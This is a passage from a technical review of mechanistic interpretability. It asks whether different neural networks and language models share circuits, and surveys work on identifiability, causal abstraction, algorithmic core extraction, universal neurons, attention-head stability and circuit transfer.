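Whether transformers have any other symmetries is only partly settled. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterises the symmetries of a single layer with several heads. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) does so for deep stacks of a simplified attention layer without the softmax, for generic weights (all but exceptional cases). *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the question open for deep models with nonlinear attention. Later that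 year, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studied stacks of normalised attention layers but left layers with several heads for future work. None of these results covers a complete transformer with feed-forward blocks and a residual stream.

### Why large models don't meet the conditions

Even a theorem for complete transformers would probably need three conditions that large trained models don't meet:

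- **The same kind of architecture.** Fefferman's theorem doesn't require two networks to have the same depth and widths, because their function determines both. But this means that two networks of different sizes can't compute the same function and both satisfy his conditions. Models from different developers usually differ in size, and often in the type of unit as well.
- **No redundant neurons.** Méloux and colleagues cite pruning studies which suggest that only a fraction of a trained network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. A network with spare neurons can duplicate some and leave others unused.
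- **Equal outputs on a whole region of inputs.** For tanh networks, any small region is enough, because a smooth function of this kind is determined everywhere by its values on one interval. For ReLU networks, the region has to include the creases. Text provides no such region, because a language model only ever receives the embeddings of the tokens in its vocabulary, which are isolated points. Two models would also have to agree on all the vectors in between, which no text produces and no training example constrains.

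The two XOR networks fail the last condition. They agree on the four binary inputs, but at a = b = 0.5 network A returns relu(1) − 2 relu(0) = 1 and network B returns 0. A's function has creases along the lines a + b = 0 and a + b = 1, while B's has one along a = b. Because the functions differ, a theorem about equal functions can't imply that the networks' circuits match. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when finitely many inputs can determine a ReLU network's weights. The XOR networks show that the four binary inputs are not enough.

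Even if two networks agreed on the whole square between the four inputs, their weights could still differ. A's first unit, relu(a + b), is active everywhere inside the square. Adding 1 to its bias and subtracting 1 from the network's output would change nothing there, so the network's values on the square don't determine that unit's bias.

### Linear networks and the pressure of noise

The theorems also depend on a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Linear networks have no such function, which is why Braun and colleagues could vary the networks' hidden vectors so freely.

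A network with one hidden unit shows why having to tolerate noisy weights restricts this freedom, while having to tolerate noisy inputs doesn't. To compute y = 4x, its two weights must multiply to 4. Suppose x has an average square of 1, and add a little noise of variance σ², either to the input or to both weights:

| First weight | Second weight | Extra error from noisy input | Extra error from noisy weights |
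|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16σ² | 8σ² |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16σ² | 64.25σ² |

(The last column leaves out a tiny term, σ⁴, which is the same in both rows.)

Noise in the input passes through the whole function, so its effect depends only on the product of the weights, which is 4 in both cases. Noise in the weights affects each solution differently and adds the least error to the balanced one. In larger networks, with the noise scaled suitably, the extra error from noisy weights is proportional to the total squared hidden activations plus the total squared output weights.

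Minimising this sum determines the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Minimising the total squared weights does too, but generally gives different vectors, though the two solutions coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So for two networks' hidden vectors to match in general, training must have minimised the same quantity in both, which a shared task doesn't guarantee.

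Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The score depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had learned, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function, unless one knows what pressures shaped their representations.

Their experiments suggest that something similar is true of ReLU networks, though they have no complete theory for these. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image. In other tests, they added unused neurons, duplicated neurons, or rescaled weights without changing the function. Noise in the weights then damaged the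 altered networks faster than the originals, although duplicating neurons did less harm than the other changes because the noise partly averaged out. Braun and colleagues conclude that robustness to such noise may help explain why networks converge, but they call it an inductive bias (a tendency of training), not a general principle.

### Many explanations of one network

Even when two networks have identical weights, researchers can disagree about which algorithm they run. Méloux and colleagues found 85 sufficient circuits in one small XOR network, with hundreds of consistent interpretations for each. They first searched for circuits, then assigned a logic gate to each neuron.

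They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. Leaving out trivial variations, a network of the right depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR. For a given formula, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate values to groups of neurons, and kept an assignment if interchange interventions always produced the output that the formula predicts. In the same XOR network, just two formulas gave 159 assignments that passed this test, excluding any that another assignment made redundant.

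They repeated both searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one, and no network had exactly one reading in the circuit-first search. The true numbers of circuits and readings are higher, because they skipped the densest circuits and assigned each logic gate to only one neuron in the circuit-first search.

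To check a larger network, they trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced the behavior of those layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of these disagreements are slight. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings. In several of them, the first two neurons compute "not both" and "neither". In one of these readings, a later neuron computes the OR of the two values, while in another it copies "not both". The outputs would differ only if "not both" were false and "neither" were true, which no input can produce. An intervention could create this combination by taking "not both" from the input 11 and "neither" from 00, and might show which reading is right.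 But interventions don't settle every case, since different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly.

### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if their states can be translated so that intervening on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons, researchers first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They then replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, invert the map, and let the network finish its computation.

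Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to a rotation or reflection, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text,
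- no layer gives two inputs the same activation vector,
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output,
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, and
- the network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activation vector, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can label each vector with the intermediate value the algorithm would compute for that input, and send each combination produced by a swap to a vector that makes the network give the desired output. The map then performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

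Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. The team tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a neural network as the alignment map. Interchange accuracy was near perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, interchange accuracy was over 80% for an untrained network.

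The theorem doesn't apply to the two XOR networks, because each gives two different inputs the same hidden vector. But the theorem is rarely this easy to rule out for a transformer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely gives every input its own vector at every layer.

### How far further criteria narrow the choice

The obvious reply is to require explanations to pass more tests. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones helps. For the largest Pythia model, the interchange accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task themselves. The restriction also wouldn't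 solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because their conflicting explanations didn't need complicated maps.

Testing the map on new kinds of input also exposes some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of the nonlinear map dropped sharply, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. But in the main experiments, including those on untrained networks, the same maps did generalise to new examples.

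Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that needing one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out, but they didn't test whether this would leave only one explanation.

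Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Comparing two networks requires more, because a researcher who stops at the first algorithm that passes the tests could find the same one in both. Applying the same tests to both networks and comparing all the explanations that pass would be more informative, but so far such an exhaustive search is possible only for very small networks.

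## Circuits compared across trained language models

Nobody can list every valid explanation of a large language model, so researchers comparing these models have to decide what to look for. Some look for a small subspace that each model uses to perform a task. Others try to match individual neurons or attention heads, or compare the circuits that an automated search finds. Models look much more alike when researchers compare subspaces than when they compare neurons, heads or circuits.

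### Extracting an algorithmic core

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, borrows an idea from control theory. Many different linear systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. But if an engineer strips out every internal state that the inputs can't affect, and every state that can't affect the outputs, the system that remains is unique up to an invertible linear map. Transformers aren't linear and have no such theorem, so Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), applies the idea empirically to one layer at a time:

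1. Record the layer's activation vectors for many inputs, subtract their average, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each input, calculate how much a small change in each direction would alter the outputs that matter for the task. These sensitivities, called Jacobians, form a matrix J.
3. Apply the singular value decomposition to HJᵀ and keep the r strongest modes.
4. Convert those modes back into directions in activation space. The subspace they span is the core.

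The product HJᵀ selects directions along which activations vary and changes affect later layers. ACE drops a direction that fails either condition, however strongly it meets the other.

The core then has to pass two tests. It is sufficient if the network still does the task when the layer keeps only the part of each activation vector that lies in the core. It is necessary if performance falls to about chance when that part is removed. A subspace can pass only one of these tests. For example, if a network stores the same answer in two places, either place may be sufficient, but neither is necessary.

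### Markov chains: a match that the task nearly guarantees

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers of width 64, with different seeds, on sequences of four symbols. At each step the current symbol repeats with 75% probability and otherwise changes to the next one in a fixed cycle, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. All three networks reached 74.8%, although the cosine similarity between their weights was near zero. Each had a three-dimensional core. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% when only the core was kept, and fell to between 24% and 26%, about chance, when the core was removed.

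The three cores lay at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another and overlapped by about 3%. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64 on average, or about 5%. The low overlap doesn't show that the networks work differently, because networks trained from different seeds use different coordinates. Once CCA allowed for a change of coordinates, the cores matched closely, with two correlations of 0.999 and a third between 0.93 and 0.96.

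Schiffman also fitted a matrix for each network that predicts the core's next vector from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so comparing them between networks doesn't require aligning the networks first. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every transition table has, the chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The fitted matrices for all three networks had the pair 0.75 ± 0.25i, and their remaining eigenvalues were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

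Networks could produce these matches just by identifying the current symbol. The best prediction depends only on that symbol, so a core needs just four vectors, one per symbol. With their average subtracted, the four vectors span three dimensions, and a linear map can turn any such set into any other. Two cores that only identify the current symbol would therefore have a CCA score of 1. The fitted matrix would also have the right eigenvalues, because it would measure how often one symbol follows another in the data. The networks share a subspace that encodes the symbol, but this experiment can't show whether they compute anything in the same way.

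The control experiments help interpret other CCA results. Across twelve networks, even random three-dimensional subspaces had two high correlations, averaging 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation, at 0.16, clearly separated them from the cores, which scored 0.95. Schiffman also picked the three directions that correlated best between two networks' entire hidden states. These were neither sufficient nor necessary, so the directions two networks share most closely may not be the ones they use.

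### Modular addition: cores that grow

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. They memorised the training pairs early but answered new ones correctly only after about 800 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed jump known as grokking. At that point each network developed a core that was necessary and sufficient.

Schiffman fitted a matrix that maps the core's average vector for each answer to its average vector for the next answer. Before grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle of the complex plane. Afterwards they moved onto the circle, as they should if adding 1 rotates the core's vectors. ACE had found the circular structure even though it was not set up to look for waves. The networks all used rotations, but at different frequencies, much as other networks trained on this task do.

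With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 over 20,000 epochs. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but far more had to be removed to make the network fail. When Schiffman switched weight decay off at epoch 900, the cores stayed small.

A penalty on large weights can make a representation bigger because it adds up squares, which favours many weak rotations over one strong one. If one rotation of strength 1 separates the right answer well enough, the penalty is 1. Ten equally useful rotations of strength 0.1 achieve the same separation for a penalty of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. By the end of training, the networks with weight decay used nearly all 26 possible frequencies. This count is less secure than the earlier evidence, because a core with about 50 dimensions can fit a nearly cyclic matrix to almost any arrangement of 53 points.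 But it agrees with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, in which the best network uses every frequency.

If the count is right, weight decay should eventually make networks with different seeds more alike. They would have different rotations soon after grokking but might have the same set much later.

The same argument predicts that the delay before grokking shrinks as weight decay or the modulus increases, since each extra rotation adds to the drift towards the general solution. The measured delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, and networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not generalise within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also means more training examples, but adding examples without new rotations did little to shorten the delay.

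### Subject–verb agreement: one direction in six models

Schiffman then studied six published language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The prompts were phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", after which the verb must agree with "key", not "cabinets". Schiffman used ACE to look for directions that affect the logits of "are" and "were" relative to those of "is" and "was".

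In every model, the core needed only one direction in a late layer. The table shows the AUC, which is how often a plural prompt got a higher plural score than a singular prompt. An AUC of 1 means always, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means never. To flip the core, Schiffman reflected the activations along that direction, which turns a singular value into a plural one.

| Model | Layer | Unaltered | Only the core | Core removed | Core flipped |
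|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the core made the models perform worse than chance. The second noun in these prompts always had the opposite number to the subject, so the models were probably making the verb agree with that noun once they lost the subject's number. This would also explain why they did better with only the core than with all their activations.

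The direction also controls grammar in longer texts. Schiffman flipped it whenever a model was likely to produce one of the four verbs, and GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". The errors spread to verbs that ACE hadn't used, such as "has" and "have".

Schiffman compared the models by measuring each prompt's position along each model's direction. These positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the part explained by the two nouns' grammatical number, so the models also tend to agree on finer differences between prompts.

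This is good evidence of a shared feature direction with the same effect, but it is little evidence about the steps before it. A model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" must have the subject's number in some form by the time it predicts the verb. In GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2, the core is in the last layer, where almost no computation remains. One model could have found the subject by tracking the grammar of the phrase and another by favouring the first noun, and both would have the same direction near the end.

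### Indirect objects: two cores and a link between them

A task with an intermediate step reveals more about the computation. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". One way to find it is to notice that "John" appears twice and choose the other name. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small's performance on it to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

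Schiffman first looked for a core at the last word of the prompt in the same six models. Flipping a core of 7 to 21 dimensions made the models choose the wrong name almost every time. But removing the core left the AUC between 0.80 and 1.00, so the models could still get the answer from elsewhere.

Two cores worked better, one at the second "John" and another at the last word. Together they had between 16 and 143 dimensions, less than 5% of each model's width. On new sentences with new names, AUC stayed above 0.99 with only these cores and fell to between 0.53 and 0.69 without them, where guessing would give 0.5. Flipping either core alone reversed the answer.

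The core at the repeated name apparently contains two signals, one that identifies the name and one that seems to indicate whether it was the first or second name in the sentence. Changing both signals together reversed the answer in all six models, but changing only one did not reliably reverse it. Finding the same combination in every model is better evidence of a common intermediate step than matching outputs would be.

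Schiffman next used ordinary activations to fit a matrix A that predicts the core at the last word from the core at the repeated name. To test A, Schiffman replaced a model's core at the repeated name with the one from a sentence in which the other name repeats. The matrix predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the last word.

A matrix from one model can also make this prediction in another. To use LLaMA's matrix in Gemma, one converts Gemma's core at the repeated name into LLaMA's coordinates, applies LLaMA's A, and converts the result into Gemma's coordinates for the last word. The table gives the share of the change that each prediction explained:

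| Target model | Own matrix | Matrices from the other five models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Large | 74% | 50% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma-2 | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 79% | 51% |

The average was 60% for borrowed matrices and 77% for the models' own. When Schiffman shuffled the prompts used to align the models, borrowed matrices explained nothing.

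The transfer partly follows from the alignment. If one linear map relates two models' cores at the repeated name, and another relates their cores at the last word, then a matrix that links the two places in one model will roughly link them in the other. The result still describes computation, because it predicts how a model responds to an internal change. All six models keep a similar quantity at the repeated name, and it has a similar effect on another quantity at the last word.

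This amounts to a shared algorithm described in two steps, but not a shared circuit. ACE doesn't identify the heads that detect the repetition or the ones that carry the result forward, and these heads could differ completely between models. The task also favours the two-step description, since a model that processes text from left to right has no information about which name repeats until it reaches the repetition. Schiffman doesn't claim that the circuits match, and argues that researchers should study what stays the same when circuits differ. "Shared subspaces with shared dynamics" is therefore the better description, though on Markov chains the dynamics come from the data.

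### Matching neurons

Showing that models share circuits requires comparing their components. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found "universal" neurons, whose activations correlated strongly with those of a neuron in another model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025) used the same method on five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training.

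They recorded every neuron's activations on five million tokens of text and found the neuron in another model whose activations correlated most strongly with it. Some correlation would arise even if individual neurons had no special role, so they also measured the highest correlation after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its original correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

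Only 4.7% of neurons met this standard after 100,000 training steps, and 5.7% after 300,000. The final figure was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. These are averages over comparisons between one reference model and each of the others, so the share of neurons with a match in all five models could be smaller. More than 80% of the neurons that became universal were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last layers.

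The universal neurons seem to matter, since setting them to zero changed the models' predictions considerably, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the non-universal neurons to zero had a minimal effect. This comparison needs checking, because the paper doesn't say how many neurons were removed, and it would be very surprising if a model could lose 94% of its neurons with little effect.

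Olah and colleagues had asked for evidence of the same pattern of weights over several layers, and correlated activations in one neuron out of twenty are still far from that.

### Matching attention heads

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that appear most often in published circuits. They trained 26 small transformer designs, using 50 seeds for each design except the largest ones, which were the size of GPT-2 Small and got five seeds each. For each head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern across 100 prompts.

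In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity between best-matching heads was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The dip was larger in deeper models and for longer prompts. When heads could be matched with heads in any layer, most best matches were still at a similar depth, but the matches for heads in the middle layers were more spread out.

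The early and late layers scored high partly because heads in those layers resembled others in the same layer, which makes a good match easier to find. Several heads could also share the same match, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that two layers contain the same set of heads.

In deeper layers, the unstable heads had more influence on the model than other heads in the same layer, so they aren't simply redundant. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, as one would expect if models share subspaces but write to them with different components. Weight decay made the heads considerably more alike across copies of a model. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that weight decay should help when, as here, all the copies have the same architecture and are trained on the same data.

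Circuits can also keep the same algorithm while their components change. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for IOI and other tasks through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, summarise the result as a stable algorithm with fluctuating components, and point out that Tigges and colleagues compared whole heads. In their own tests, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only those in the circuit, raised the circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Comparing whole heads could therefore miss differences in how those heads connect.

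### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Automated methods look for circuits by treating a model as a graph. Each attention head or feed-forward block is a node, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. One such method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time, removes those that barely affect the predictions, and keeps the rest as the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that followed them. The team searched separately for circuits for words in four frequency bands and for a mixed sample, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran each search on three samples of words, which produced 75 circuits.

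Circuits from different frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from different samples of the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 37%. In the smallest model, the figures were 79% and 76%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the small extra difference matters by adding the edges found for only one band to those found for every band. These edges improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that the model represents common and rare words interchangeably. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many workable subsets of the same mechanism.

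To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components. They then ran the tests on these models and found different circuits with different functions.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, subject matter or difficulty. Then they found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked whether it worked on other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

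In one of the tasks, the model is given a list of objects and the boxes they are in, and has to name what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The further apart two objects were in the list, the less their circuits overlapped and the worse each circuit performed on questions about the other object.

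The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because one team varied how common the words were and the other varied their position in a list. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth item in a list could plausibly require different steps from finding the first. Both teams used transfer to test for a shared mechanism, though they interpreted partial transfer differently. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. By Rai and colleagues' standard, the result might have counted as transfer in only one direction.

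The 86 one-way pairs are therefore ambiguous. A circuit might fail on another variant because it lacks edges that are redundant for the prompts used to find it but needed for others. Rai and colleagues resampled their test prompts to allow for noise, but this doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, but they make up only 5% of the total, and none came from the arithmetic or sequence-completion tasks.

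### What this means for comparing models

Both teams varied the inputs to a single model, so neither tested whether two models share a mechanism. But their results reveal problems with any comparison of circuits from different models.

Comparing circuits between models requires a baseline from repeated searches within each model, just as comparing sparse autoencoder features does. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits found by two searches of the same network shared no more than 40% of their edges, so a 40% overlap between two models' circuits for a task would not necessarily mean that the models work differently. The baseline varies with the method and the task. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the circuits found by three searches of the same models with different seeds and prompts overlapped by 80% to 100%.

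A circuit that scores well may contain more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with the task about boxes, the search returned a single circuit that recovered 92% of Llama's performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. The circuits found for each task alone failed on the other. Two models could each have a circuit that works on a mixed set of prompts but use its parts for different prompts. Researchers should therefore give both models the same prompts and compare them on each type of prompt separately.

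The transfer test is also much harder to run between models. Researchers can apply a list of edges to any prompt within one model, but to test it in another model they must first match the components. A failed transfer could then mean either that the mechanisms differ or that the match was wrong. Schiffman's linear maps avoid this problem for subspaces, but they don't identify which components perform the computation.

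### Code models: what, where and how

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) tried to separate the influence of the task, the language and the model. Wilam compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it, then checked which of these were also active when the keyword appeared only as a word, such as "for" in a comment. A construct's concept fraction is the share of these neurons that responded only to the real construct.

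Constructs with high concept fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In both models, the fractions were two to three times higher for Rust than for Python, which Wilam attributes to Rust's stricter syntax.

But the models differed in where these neurons were. For both languages, concept fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For constructs such as "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in its first few layers, while the number in DeepSeek rose gradually from about layer 10. DeepSeek also reused almost twice as many neurons between equivalent Python and Rust constructs. Wilam concludes that models share content but not the way they organise their computation.

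This agreement does not establish a shared circuit, because it concerns how many neurons respond to each construct, not what those neurons do. The constructs could fall in the same order in both models because some keywords are more ambiguous than others. The difference in location also depends on the method. Wilam used the same threshold for both models and every layer, counting a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5 or below −0.5, so a difference in the typical size of activations could shift the peak.

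The only causal evidence is for Qwen on Python. Removing the neurons specific to a construct clearly had the expected effect for four constructs and narrowly did for two. For "break", removing random neurons had a larger effect than removing the specific ones. With only two models, Wilam can't tell whether their differences come from architecture, training data or seeds.

### Shared data, shared designs and easy tasks

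The same uncertainty applies to the similarities. The GPT-2 copies shared one training set and the Pythia models shared another, so agreement within each group shows that a feature persists across seeds or sizes, but doesn't show whether it would persist if the data changed. Schiffman's six models come from four families with different training sets and tokenizers, but all of them learned to predict English text, much of it from the web, and their training data presumably overlaps a good deal. If common patterns in language determine where "singular" and "plural" lie, models could share that direction for the same reason they share a circle of months.

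All six models are also transformers with a residual stream, which makes it easy for a late layer to collect an answer along a few directions, regardless of which components supplied it. The number directions matched more closely within the GPT-2 family than between families, but the three GPT-2 models share both training data and design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

The choice of task probably also favours agreement between models. Subject–verb agreement and IOI each have two candidate answers, and the models usually choose correctly. ACE looks only for directions that affect the difference between those answers, so any core it finds is likely to be small. Schiffman leaves open-ended reasoning, where the right intermediate steps are much less obvious, to future work.
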